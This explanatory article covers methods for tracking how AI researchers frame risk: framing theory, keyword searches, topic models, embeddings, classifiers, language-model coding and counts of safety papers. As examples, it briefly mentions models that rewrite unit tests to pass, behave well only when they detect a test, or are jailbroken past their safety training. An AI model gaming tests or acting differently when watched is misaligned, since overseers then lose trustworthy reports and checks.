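# Tracking how AI researchers frame risk through large-scale text analysis

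## What does it mean to track how AI researchers frame risk?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) write a great deal about the dangers of the systems they build, and they describe those dangers in different ways. Tracking how they frame risk means collecting a large body of their writing (a corpus), labelling each text by how it presents the danger, and comparing the labels from year to year. Social scientists long did such labelling by hand. Corpora of AI papers now contain tens of thousands of abstracts, so recent studies use a language model, a program that processes and generates text, for most of the labelling and have people check some of the labels.

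Communication scholars used the word "frame" loosely until Entman (1993), in *Framing*, tried to define it. Entman describes framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and giving them more salience, which means making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable than the rest. A full frame has four parts: a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy. Many texts contain only some of these parts, and one sentence can contain several.

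A frame can sway readers without containing a false statement. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options were described by how many people would be saved, 72% chose the programme certain to save 200. Only 22% chose the same programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would certainly die.

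The same can happen to a result in machine learning. Imagine that a team asks a chatbot a thousand questions about medicines and gets a dangerous dose in 60 of the answers. The errors become more common when the user wraps the question in a role-play or writes it in African American English, and they almost vanish when the prompt mentions that the conversation is a test. A short paper has room to feature only one of these patterns, so the same result could lead to three different papers.

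| | Security flaw | Fairness problem | Sign of misalignment (the system pursues something its developers did not intend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Users can get round the safeguards | Some patients get worse advice than others | The model behaves well only when it detects a test |
| Cause | Malicious prompts and weak filters | Training data with too little of the dialect | Training that rewarded the appearance of safety |
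| Moral judgement | Attackers are to blame, and a careless vendor | The company harms people whom medicine already serves badly | The developer is releasing a system it cannot vouch for |
| Remedy | Better filters, more simulated attacks | Audits by group, work with patients | Monitoring, study of the model's internals |

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to label 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Several of those papers show that filters for toxic language, or the training meant to make models harmless, work badly for speakers of African American English. These tools are part of safety work, but the papers present the harm as a matter of ethics. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

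Entman also warned that coders, the people or programs that assign the labels, often add up the positive and negative mentions in a text and ignore how prominent each one is. In an AI abstract, an opening line about catastrophic risk may only introduce a paper about something else. Silva dealt with this by scoring each candidate paper from 1 to 3 by how central the concern was and dropping the 1s. That removed 990 of the 3,172 papers that had passed a first screen for safety, which gives some idea of how much a simple count of mentions can overstate attention to safety.

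### Attention share, frame, stance and belief

It takes separate evidence to show that there are more papers about a danger, that researchers describe it differently, that they take it more seriously, and that they have changed their minds. It is easy to assume that each of these claims implies the next.

Attention share is the fraction of all papers in a set, in a given year, that are about a subject. Measuring how it changes requires counting papers from the same venues under the same definitions each year, then dividing by the total those venues published. The conferences in Silva's corpus accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so the number of papers on a subject could nearly triple without its share changing. Safety's share did grow, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Counts and shares can also move in opposite directions. In *Contending Frames*, a study from Georgetown University's Center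 for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) cite their earlier finding that in three news outlets, the number of articles casting AI as a race between rivals kept growing after 2012, while the proportion of AI articles that did so peaked in 2015.

A change in framing is measured among the papers already about a subject, as a shift in the mix of problems, causes, victims and remedies they describe. Suppose that 20 papers in a thousand study harmful chatbot answers one year and 80 in a thousand the next, and that half of them in both years treat the answers as a security flaw. Attention has quadrupled, but the framing has not changed. Some texts may also have no clear frame. Imbrie and colleagues searched 125,567 news articles that mentioned AI for the typical phrases of four frames, and found at least one frame in 2.6% of them. Much of the rest was plain business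 reporting. Technical abstracts may well be similar, since many propose a method and report a score without any account of who is harmed or who is to blame.

Stance is the position an author takes, in a text, on a claim such as "this risk is serious". It can change while the frame stays the same. For example, two papers may both present loss of control over AI as the problem, one to warn of it and the other to call it overblown. Both papers use the same words, so identifying their stances requires reading the claim in context. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to identify stances in 163 papers that engage with both AI safety and AI ethics. For each risk or countermeasure, the model recorded whether the paper endorses it, accepts it with conditions, contests it or merely describes it. Of 1,254 such judgements, 70.9% were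 endorsements, 26.3% were conditional and only 1.4% contested the risk or countermeasure. Disagreement about risk may be more common among researchers than these figures suggest, because someone who thinks a danger is imaginary will usually write about something else, leaving no stance to code.

Texts are indirect evidence of what researchers believe. Entman places frames in four locations (the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture) and notes that the frames in one need not match those in another. An author may mention misuse because a reviewer will expect it, or leave out a private worry because the paper is about optimisation. Direct evidence comes from asking people, in interviews or in repeated polls such as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines text analysis of millions of newspaper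 articles and social media posts with interviews of 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The best evidence that beliefs have changed is the same people answering the same question differently at two dates. If different people answer, the average can change even if nobody has changed their mind (a composition effect).

Which of the four someone needs depends on their purpose. Funders mostly want attention share, because it shows which problems already have people working on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a list from more than 100 contributors, is explicitly meant to inform research funding and holds that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. Policymakers ask what experts think, which is a question about stance and belief, but they are also exposed to frames. Gyevnár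 and Kasirzadeh argue that the tension between the safety and ethics camps affects which risks governments prioritise and which they sideline. Imbrie and colleagues urge officials to monitor public narratives about AI because public confidence limits what policy can do. Historians of science study the frames themselves. When a technology is new, rival groups hold what Anthis and colleagues call "framing contests", and dated texts can show who was winning and when. Forecasters have the most speculative interest. They hope that changes in language come before changes in what researchers build, which would make language a leading indicator.

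### Safety, ethics, reliability and capability

Almost every measure of this kind begins by sorting papers into fields, but the fields have no agreed boundaries. Silva's codebook, the written rules the labelling models followed, is a convenient place to start.

- **Safety** research, in the narrow sense of frontier safety, aims to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.
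- **Ethics** research deals with harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody answers.
- **Reliability** research covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation in narrow or already deployed models.
- **Capability** research makes systems better at tasks in general. Silva has no class for it, only a remainder, "general ML", which also takes in learning theory and datasets.

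Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, identify three competing definitions of the field. The broadest counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. Another covers only catastrophic harm from future systems. The third treats safety as a branch of engineering that uses engineering methods, which would exclude much philosophical and policy work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition because how the field is defined affects which research gets priority and whose experts are heard in public debate. Silva chose a narrow definition because it matches the one in AI companies' own safety policies. Both choices have arguments behind them, but they produce different charts.

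Official documents don't settle what counts as AI safety. Casper and colleagues describe safety research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and include reliable systems in its scope, but note that other authors define it differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, treats trustworthiness as the broader category and lists "safe" as one trait alongside "valid and reliable", "secure and resilient" and fair. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment doesn't belong under safety, because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still do harm.

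The line between safety and security is just as loose. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. By that definition, the role-play version of the chatbot paper is about security. Silva's rules count attacks on language models as safety, and papers on attacks and defences make up 25% of the safety class. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, makes up another 35%, though a good part of it could arguably be classed as reliability. More than half of what Silva counts as safety is therefore in areas where a reasonable person might draw the line differently.

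Safety and capability are also hard to separate because the same work can serve both. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes judging a method by whether it improves the balance between the two, and recommends checking whether it also raises general scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. They combined a dozen general tests into one capability score per model and correlated it with scores on tests presented as safety tests. For MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. They conclude that only goals that can be empirically separated from general progress should count as safety. This rule may be too strict, since a property can improve with capability and still be worth studying for safety. But it does expose a weakness in coding abstracts,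 because the label "safety" reflects how researchers present their work, and they can present capability gains as safety work.

The division between safety and ethics researchers is partly social. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one group. In their summary, the safety side understands alignment as control, while the ethics side understands it as justice.

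### The texts

| Text | Who writes it | For whom | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint on arXiv, a public server | Any researcher, before or instead of peer review | Other researchers, quickly | 1991 for physics, 1998 for a computer science section |
| Conference paper | Research teams whose work reviewers accepted | Reviewers and fellow specialists | 1987 for NeurIPS, 2013 for ICLR (both general machine learning), 2018 for the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES |
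| Review on OpenReview, a website for open peer review | Anonymous referees, often authors of other submissions | The organisers who decide, and the authors | 2013, with the first ICLR |
| Impact statement | The paper's own authors, at the conference's request | Reviewers and readers | 2020 at NeurIPS, which moved to a checklist in 2021 |
| Talk | Speakers, often senior ones whom the organisers invite | A hall, and later anyone with the recording | As old as the conferences, with patchy public recordings before the 2010s |

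The choice of sources can decide a result. Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv because preprints have not passed peer review and because many authors also submit the same paper to a conference, so it would be counted twice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the opposite approach for safety research, adding papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because the field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and its researchers often publish preprints and blog posts. Both decisions are sensible, but a corpus of conference papers alone will miss safety work that stays on company websites. If those same researchers begin submitting to conferences, the corpus will show growth that is partly due to a change in where they publish.

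Most studies also cover only titles and abstracts. This limits the study of frames less than it might seem, because the abstract is where authors choose what to emphasize. But abstracts are a poor guide to what researchers believe.

### Checking the labels

Every labeller makes mistakes, and four numbers describe these mistakes. In an invented example, careful human readers decide that 20 of 100 abstracts are about frontier safety. Their decisions are the reference labels. A language model then labels the same 100 abstracts.

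| | Humans: safety | Humans: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: safety | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Model: not safety | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the model's safety labels that are right (16 of 24, or 67%). Recall is the share of the real safety papers that the model found (16 of 20, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of the other papers that the model wrongly labeled as safety (8 of 80, or 10%). Those eight mistakes are a small share of the other papers but a third of the safety labels. The model also reports 24 safety papers when there are 20. If it had missed eight safety papers instead of four, its total would have been exactly right, but eight of the 20 papers it labeled would have been wrong. That is tolerable for measuring safety's share of attention but bad for studying how safety papers are worded.

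Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders, corrected for chance. Here the model and the humans agree on 88 of 100 abstracts. The model labels 24% of abstracts "safety" and the humans label 20%. If both assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree on "safety" for 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of abstracts and on "not safety" for 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%, a total of 65.6%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are conventionally called "substantial".

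Kappa's correction for chance agreement is largest when one label dominates. Silva had a second language model judge again whether safety or ethics was central to each paper. The two models agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46, because 77% of the papers got a yes and much of the agreement could be expected by chance. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that handles uneven labels better, gave 0.79 for the same data. Kappa also treats the two coders as equals, whereas precision and recall assume that the reference labels are true. Two models can therefore have a high kappa while making the same mistakes. Silva's human check could not catch these shared mistakes because it covered only the papers on which the models disagreed.

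## How does a program turn papers into a measure of framing?

Researchers choose a corpus, write a codebook, label the corpus, check the labels, and turn them into a share for each year. Choices at each step can change the result. Silva documented most of these choices, so that study is a good one to follow from start to finish.

### From a corpus to a yearly share

Silva took titles and abstracts from the conferences' own websites and kept only papers in the main programme, excluding workshops and dataset tracks. Silva also dropped papers from 2026 because several conferences had not yet published theirs. An incomplete year can badly distort a chart, since the conferences that publish early may include more or less safety work than the rest.

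Conference proceedings are fairly clean, but texts from the open web need more cleaning. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, searched 18 news sites for articles from the year around ChatGPT's launch and retrieved 15,539. They removed 4,827 duplicates and near-duplicates, 132 articles in other languages, and 4,525 pages that never mentioned AI in the article itself, which left 6,055. If reprints had become more common after the launch, counting the raw pages would have exaggerated the growth in coverage.

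The next step is to write a codebook, where most of the effort goes into borderline cases. Silva classifies a method for training a model without exposing private data as ethics, but an attack that extracts training data from a language model as safety. Social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless the paper treats it mainly as a frontier problem, for instance by testing safety filters. Rules like these partly determine the results. Silva acknowledges that race research falls in the ethics class partly because of how the classes are defined, and therefore also recorded separately whether each abstract describes the harm in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics.

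A detailed codebook also makes labels more consistent. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to insistent users, six language models labelled 198 conversations under two sets of instructions. Their agreement with the author's labels ranged from a kappa of 0.68 to 0.81 with marker rules written in advance, and from 0.84 to 0.91 with the full codebook. The same person wrote the codebook and the reference labels, so some of this gain may come from the models picking up that person's habits.

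Silva labelled in two stages to save money. First, a cheap model without step-by-step reasoning read all 69,290 abstracts and put each into one class. It was told to keep doubtful papers, because a later stage could remove a wrong inclusion but couldn't recover a discarded paper. This left 8,374 papers. A second model then read those with a prompt of about 4,100 words and recorded how central the concern was, what kind of evidence the paper used, and whether it mentioned harm to people. Before labelling a paper's treatment of race, the model had to copy out the phrase that supported the label, which a person can then check. The two stages cost about 81% less than running the long prompt on everything.

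To check the labels, Silva reran the two stages on samples of 400 and 454 papers, using a model from a different developer. The two models' agreement on whether to keep or drop a paper had a kappa of 0.89. One of the two authors then reviewed all 131 disagreements on labels that mattered and sided with the original model in 73% of them. In the first stage, however, the author sided with the original model in only 12 of 30 disagreements. In the other 18, it had kept papers it should have dropped, as one would expect from a model instructed to keep doubtful papers.

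The last step is arithmetic. Silva found 34 safety papers among 6,946 in 2020, which is a share of 0.49%. A count that small could easily have been 25 or 45 in a slightly different year, so the share needs an interval. Silva uses Wilson intervals for other proportions in the study, and the formula works here too. For a share p among n papers it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

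where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives 0.35% to 0.68% for 2020. For 2025, with 1,282 safety papers among 20,160, it gives 6.0% to 6.7%. The simpler textbook interval can dip below zero when the count is tiny, and Wilson's can't.

The interval covers only chance variation in which papers appear. It leaves out labelling errors, which can be much larger. If a coder wrongly labelled 1% of the other papers in 2020 as safety papers, the error would add 69 papers, twice the number Silva counted. Statistical corrections for such errors exist, but they need good reference labels.

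### Four abstracts to test the methods

Researchers have five main ways of labelling the texts. The four abstracts below are invented, and each causes trouble for at least one method.

| Name | Abstract |
|---|---|
| Scan paper | We present a network for the alignment of brain scans taken months apart. It halves the registration error and runs in under a second. |
| Test-rewriting paper | We trained language models to write code that passes unit tests. Several learned to edit the tests instead, and did so more often when the prompt implied that nobody would look. We propose a monitor that reads the models' reasoning. |
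| Jailbreak paper | We describe a prompt that defeats the safety training of six chatbots in most attempts. Malicious users could exploit it today. A simple input filter blocks it. |
| Sceptical paper | Many authors warn that AI poses an existential risk through loss of control. We review their evidence and find it thin. Such warnings distract from the harm that hiring software already does to applicants. |

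### Keyword lists

The oldest method is to search for a list of terms. Suppose the list for frontier safety is "alignment", "safety", "existential risk" and "loss of control". The search wrongly flags the scan paper, because "alignment" is also the ordinary word for matching one image to another. It misses the test-rewriting paper, which is about misaligned models but describes them in plain words. Adding "monitor" to the list would catch that paper, along with many others about monitoring patients and power grids. The search correctly flags the jailbreak paper. It also flags the sceptical paper, but cannot record that this paper rejects the warnings it mentions.

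Imbrie and colleagues used a more careful version of this method for *Contending Frames*. They had already annotated 10,000 news articles by hand, and they drew on that work to write search rules for four frames:

- **AI Competition**: a mention of AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik".
- **Killer Robots**: a mention of AI in an article with terms such as "autonomous weapons", "laws of war" or "human control".
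- **World Without Work**: AI along with "mass joblessness", "jobs eliminated" and the like, or "replace" close to "job".
- **Economic Gold Rush**: AI along with "golden opportunity", "AI revolution" and similar phrases.

They ran the rules over 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources, published between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI and 3,207 used at least one of the frames. AI Competition came up 1,702 times, World Without Work 688, Economic Gold Rush 670 and Killer Robots 480.

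Anyone can rerun such rules and get the same answer, which isn't true of most of the alternatives. But the rules detect a frame only by its stock phrases. The Killer Robots list also contains "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", so the sceptical paper would count as Killer Robots, though it mentions no weapon and disputes the threat. An article about a student AI competition would count as a race between rivals.

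Keywords identify topics much better than they identify frames. A paper about jailbreaks will almost always contain the word or a close synonym, usually several times. A frame depends on how the parts of a text relate, such as who did the harm, whose fault it was and what should follow. A paper can blame the attacker or the vendor in nearly the same words, and it may only imply the blame.

Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, compared detecting an article's topic with detecting its frames, using American news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. They wrote a codebook of seven frames, such as public health failure and racial disparities, and spelled out Entman's four elements for each. Then they trained Naive Bayes, a simple program that learns which words go with which label and ignores word order. Its agreement with the reference labels, measured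 by kappa, was 0.90 on whether an article was really about mpox and averaged 0.28 on the seven frames. People also find frames harder. In their first round, the two human coders agreed at 0.82 on relevance and 0.57 on frames.

### Topic models

A topic model needs no list. It groups texts that use similar language, and a person looks at the groups afterwards and names them.

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, was an early attempt to map the AI alignment field this way. They collected alignment research from the various media where it is published and turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers, using SPECTER, a model built for scientific papers that places related papers near one another. Then they ran k-means, which sorts the texts into a chosen number of groups. It starts with that many centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each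 centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until nothing changes. They settled on five clusters, a number they said was partly subjective, and named each one. They concluded that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel.

They also trained a classifier to find relevant papers that their collection had missed. Suggesting papers is easier than counting a field that makes up a few percent of the literature, because readers can skip a wrong suggestion, while wrongly included papers can outnumber the relevant ones in a count.

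In a large corpus, a topic model would group the scan paper with other medical imaging papers, which removes the keyword list's false positive. It would group the jailbreak paper with other work on attacks. The test-rewriting paper could end up with papers on code generation, whose vocabulary it shares, or with papers on faulty rewards, possibly depending on how many clusters the researcher chose. The model would probably group the sceptical paper with the papers it criticises.

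Topic models find subjects, and some researchers have reported those subjects as frames. Ryazanov and colleagues criticise an earlier study of AI news for this because its "frames" were clusters such as AI and healthcare. Kunjar and colleagues ran BERTopic, a popular topic model, on the mpox articles. The resulting topics overlapped with four of their seven frames, but they were only lists of keywords, without any cause or remedy. Anthis and colleagues used topic models to decide what to ask in interviews, which the method does well. They took the frames themselves from a close reading of representative texts and from the 57 interviews.

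Clusters also make trends hard to track. If a researcher adds a new year of papers and reruns the model, the cluster boundaries can shift, and earlier papers may change groups even though their text is the same.

### Word embeddings compared across years

Embeddings can also track the meaning of single words. A word's embedding is a vector that a program learns from the words around it, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers can measure semantic change, a shift in a word's meaning, by comparing vectors trained on texts from one period with vectors trained on texts from a later one.

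Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, set out the standard procedure. They trained separate embeddings for each decade, on six collections of historical texts in four languages. Two such sets can't be compared directly. Training starts from random numbers, so all the vectors of one decade may be rotated relative to those of the next, even if no word has changed. Hamilton and colleagues therefore look for the rotation Q that brings the two sets as close together as possible:

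R = the Q that minimises ‖QW₁ − W₂‖, with QᵀQ = I

Here W₁ and W₂ hold the vectors of all words in the earlier and the later period, and the condition on Q ensures that it only turns the whole set, without stretching it. After the rotation, the change in a word is the cosine distance between its old vector a and its new vector b:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A distance of 0 means the two vectors point the same way, and 1 means they are at right angles. In a simplified embedding with only two directions, one for images and one for human values, "alignment" might sit at (4, 1) in 2015 and at (1, 4) in 2025. Then a · b is 4 + 4 = 8, both lengths are √17, and the distance is 1 − 8/17, or 0.53. Real embeddings have hundreds of directions, none with a clear meaning.

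Hamilton and colleagues tested the method on 28 shifts in word meaning known to historians of language, such as "broadcast" moving from scattering seeds to transmitting signals. On a huge collection of English books, the best version got the direction of every shift right. On a cleaner but much smaller collection, it got 87.5% of the directions right, but only half of the shifts were statistically significant. That smaller collection had 410 million words over two centuries, or about 20 million a decade. If the 6,946 abstracts in Silva's corpus for 2020 average 200 words, they total about 1.4 million words. Yearly embeddings of AI abstracts are therefore likely to be noisy, especially for rarer words.

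Hamilton and colleagues instead searched for the words that had changed most, without a list of known cases. Seven of the best version's top ten were real changes. Others came from the corpus itself, such as "romance", which appeared to shift because the covers of some novels carried advertisements. They had to use fiction for this test because scientific terms dominated the list for all books, as the mix of books in the collection had changed.

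A similar distortion is likely in AI research. Suppose that people who work on brain scans and people who work on language models all keep using "alignment" as they did before, but the second group grows tenfold. The vector for "alignment" will move a long way even though no one has changed their usage. Hamilton and colleagues also proposed general laws, for instance that frequent words change meaning more slowly, but the survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) notes that later work questioned some of them.

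The method describes words rather than papers, so it gives the four abstracts no labels. Only the scan paper contains "alignment", and it shifts the word's measured meaning towards medical images. The test-rewriting paper never uses the word, so it doesn't affect that meaning.

### Classifiers trained on human labels

To train a classifier, people label a few hundred texts, and a program learns from them how to label the rest. Naive Bayes is the simplest kind of classifier. BERT and its successor DeBERTa are small language models that take word order into account but don't generate text. Trained on 400 labelled articles, BERT reached an average kappa of 0.41 on Kunjar's seven frames, and DeBERTa reached 0.45.

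The classifiers did worse on rare categories than their average scores suggest. On the most common frame, which appeared in 38% of articles, DeBERTa's kappa was 0.61, better than that of any larger language model in the study. On global relations, which appeared in 10%, its kappa fell to 0.24, and BERT scored 0. Frontier safety was far rarer than that in 2020. By Silva's count, a random sample of 400 abstracts from that year would contain about two safety papers. Researchers would have to select extra examples deliberately, and how they selected them would affect what the classifier learns.

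Classifiers also tend to produce false alarms when a category is rare. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026) trained a classifier to spot several devices in French news headlines, including threat framing. The classifier found 86% of the headlines with a threat frame, but only 42% of the headlines it flagged had one.

A classifier with reasonable training examples should label the scan paper and the jailbreak paper correctly. Whether it labels the test-rewriting paper correctly depends on whether the examples include anything similar. If the labelled abstracts come from 2020, they probably don't, since few researchers had yet published on models that cheat and hide it. The sceptical paper uses the same vocabulary as papers that warn of risk, so a classifier trained on few sceptical papers will tend to group it with the warnings.

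### Language models that follow a codebook

A researcher can now give a large language model the codebook and an abstract, and ask for the labels directly, with no training examples. Silva's two stages work this way. For the four abstracts, a codebook based on Entman's elements should lead to something like this:

| | Frontier safety research? | Problem | Cause | Remedy | Stance on frontier risk |
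|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan paper | No | None | None | None | None |
| Test-rewriting paper | Yes | Models cheat, and more so when unobserved | Training that rewards passing tests (implied) | Monitoring the models' reasoning | Treats it as real |
| Jailbreak paper | Yes | Users can defeat safeguards | Malicious users | Input filter | Treats misuse as real |
| Sceptical paper | No | Warnings draw attention away from present harms | Authors who rely on thin evidence | None | Contests it |

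This is the only one of the five methods that can fill in all the columns, but it still depends on the codebook. The test-rewriting paper never states the cause. One coder would infer it and another would leave the cell empty, so the codebook needs a rule. Kunjar and colleagues told their human coders to count only what a text states explicitly. Whether the sceptical paper counts as safety research also depends on the definition, as it did in the comparison of safety and ethics.

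In Kirchner's 2022 project, researchers grouped the texts first and worked out what the groups were afterwards. Researchers can now fix the categories in advance. They can ask the same written question about papers from 2015 and 2025, ask several questions about one abstract, and require a supporting quotation for each answer. They no longer need hundreds of labelled examples to begin, though they still need some for checking.

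Writing the codebook remains mostly human work. When Kunjar and colleagues had a language model develop one, it produced 11 frames, which matched five of the seven human ones. Even where the frames sounded alike, the same model assigned different labels depending on which codebook it used. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, a model proposed 34 categories, and several later failed the reliability check.

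The instructions can also hint at the answer. Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, refined one prompt over more than fifty attempts and found that earlier versions had named the most likely label as the default and mentioned roughly how common each label was. Removing these hints lowered the score by about 0.04. An earlier prompt had scored high because the models gave nearly every text the middle value of its category, so they agreed without using the scale. Both flaws made the results look better, and a person had to find them.

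### How well language models agree with human coders

Several recent studies compare models with people on tasks close to this one. Kunjar's human coders labelled frames in 100 articles, discussed their differences and then labelled the articles again. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* compares a language model with the majority view of its human annotators. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) is the closest to the study of AI papers. It uses titles and abstracts to sort software engineering research into 22 categories of problem and three of general research posture. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which covers the Russo-Ukrainian war, two people and a model label the stance of 150 sentences. The numbers below are Cohen's kappas.

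| Study | Task | Person with person | Model with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunjar and colleagues | Seven frames in mpox news | 0.57 before discussion, 0.84 after | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* | Threat framing in headlines | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* | Problem a paper studies | 0.62 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* | Research posture of a paper | 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.68 |
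| *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* | Stance in war news | 0.77 | 0.58 and 0.62 |

On frames and research topics, models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other before discussing their labels. The best model in the mpox study, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.63, slightly above the human coders' score before discussion and well below their score after it. That model dates from 2025, and models have improved since. The comparison also favours the humans, because the reference labels were one coder's labels from after the discussion.

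Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, ran the largest of these comparisons. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. They gave the same written instructions to 13 language models, 165 online workers and themselves, three PhD students who agreed not to discuss hard cases. Apart from one older and weaker model, the models agreed with the three students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and much more often than the online workers did. The models disagreed with one another on the same texts that people disagreed on. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose among people and between people and models.

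They conclude that human labels should not automatically be preferred when a person and a model disagree. They drafted most of the codebooks with the help of GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, which may have biased the test because such instructions may suit models better than people. However, they got the same overall result with three original, more detailed codebooks. The bigger limit is the rule against discussion. It makes the comparison fair, but Kunjar's coders went from 0.57 to 0.84 by talking, and Kunjar and colleagues failed to reproduce that gain in models through extra training and human feedback. Current models are therefore a good substitute for careful people working alone from written rules, but a team that has reached a shared reading through discussion is still a higher standard. Any reference labels for AI abstracts should come from such a team.

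Stance is harder to measure, and human labels are a less reliable benchmark for it. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. In 94% of comparisons, a language model came at least as close to the consensus of three raters as the fourth rater did. That figure includes ties, which are common on a three-point scale.

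Kucuk and colleagues studied a problem much like that of AI risk, in which researchers rarely name the positions they hold. Some cognitive scientists believe that the brain really carries out Bayesian calculations, while others use the same mathematics only as a convenient tool. Three language models scored 6,858 quotations from 210 articles on a scale between these views. Their scores agreed well overall, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on numerical scores, where 1 is perfect) of 0.80. The correlation was only 0.14 for the 859 quotations in the middle of the scale, where researchers hedged.

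The models agreed more closely on averages than on single labels. When Kucuk and colleagues combined the quotations from each article, the models ranked the articles almost identically, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. A yearly average of stance could therefore be reliable even if many single labels are close to guesses, provided that the models don't all share the same bias. This is hard to check because only one expert labelled the 251 reference quotations. In 59.5% of the articles, passages fell into at least four of the scale's seven bands, and in only 1.4% did they all fall into one. A study that assigns each paper one stance based on its abstract will miss most of that variation.

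## How much of published AI research is about safety, and how fast has that grown?

About one in 12 papers accepted at leading machine learning conferences in 2026 was about frontier safety, up from one in 300 in 2019. These figures come from a 2026 count of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) accepted over that period. Under broader definitions of safety, the share has risen far less, and by one measure it hasn't risen at all.

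### Two counts of frontier safety

For the three-conference count, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, ethics and fairness, truthfulness and reliability, or general capabilities. The AI safety class covers research on frontier systems and misalignment. Papers on hallucination, social bias or explaining an ordinary model's decisions belong in the other classes. The model then sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to each paper.

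Silva used almost the same definition on a wider corpus. It covers those three conferences plus AAAI (a general AI conference), three language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three conferences on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO).

| Year | Safety share, three conferences | Safety share, Silva's ten venues | Number of safety papers, three conferences | Number of safety papers, Silva's ten venues |
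|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | not covered | 9 of 2,701 | not covered |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 26 of 3,669 | 34 of 6,946 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 0.7% (2021 and 2022 together) | 31 of 4,674 | 126 of 16,935 (2021 and 2022 together) |
| 2022 | 1.0% | see 2021 | 48 of 4,998 | see 2021 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 | 160 of 10,736 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 370 of 8,905 | 580 of 14,513 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% | 744 of 12,249 | 1,282 of 20,160 |
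| 2026 | 8.3% | not covered | 999 of 11,979 | not covered |

Both shares stayed at 1% or below through 2022, reached 1.5% in 2023 and nearly tripled in 2024. Researchers wrote most of the papers accepted in 2024 during 2023 and early 2024, soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the timing is consistent with ChatGPT having contributed to the rise. Ethics research grew much more slowly in Silva's corpus, from 318 papers (4.6%) in 2020 to 1,213 (6.0%) in 2025, the year safety papers overtook it.

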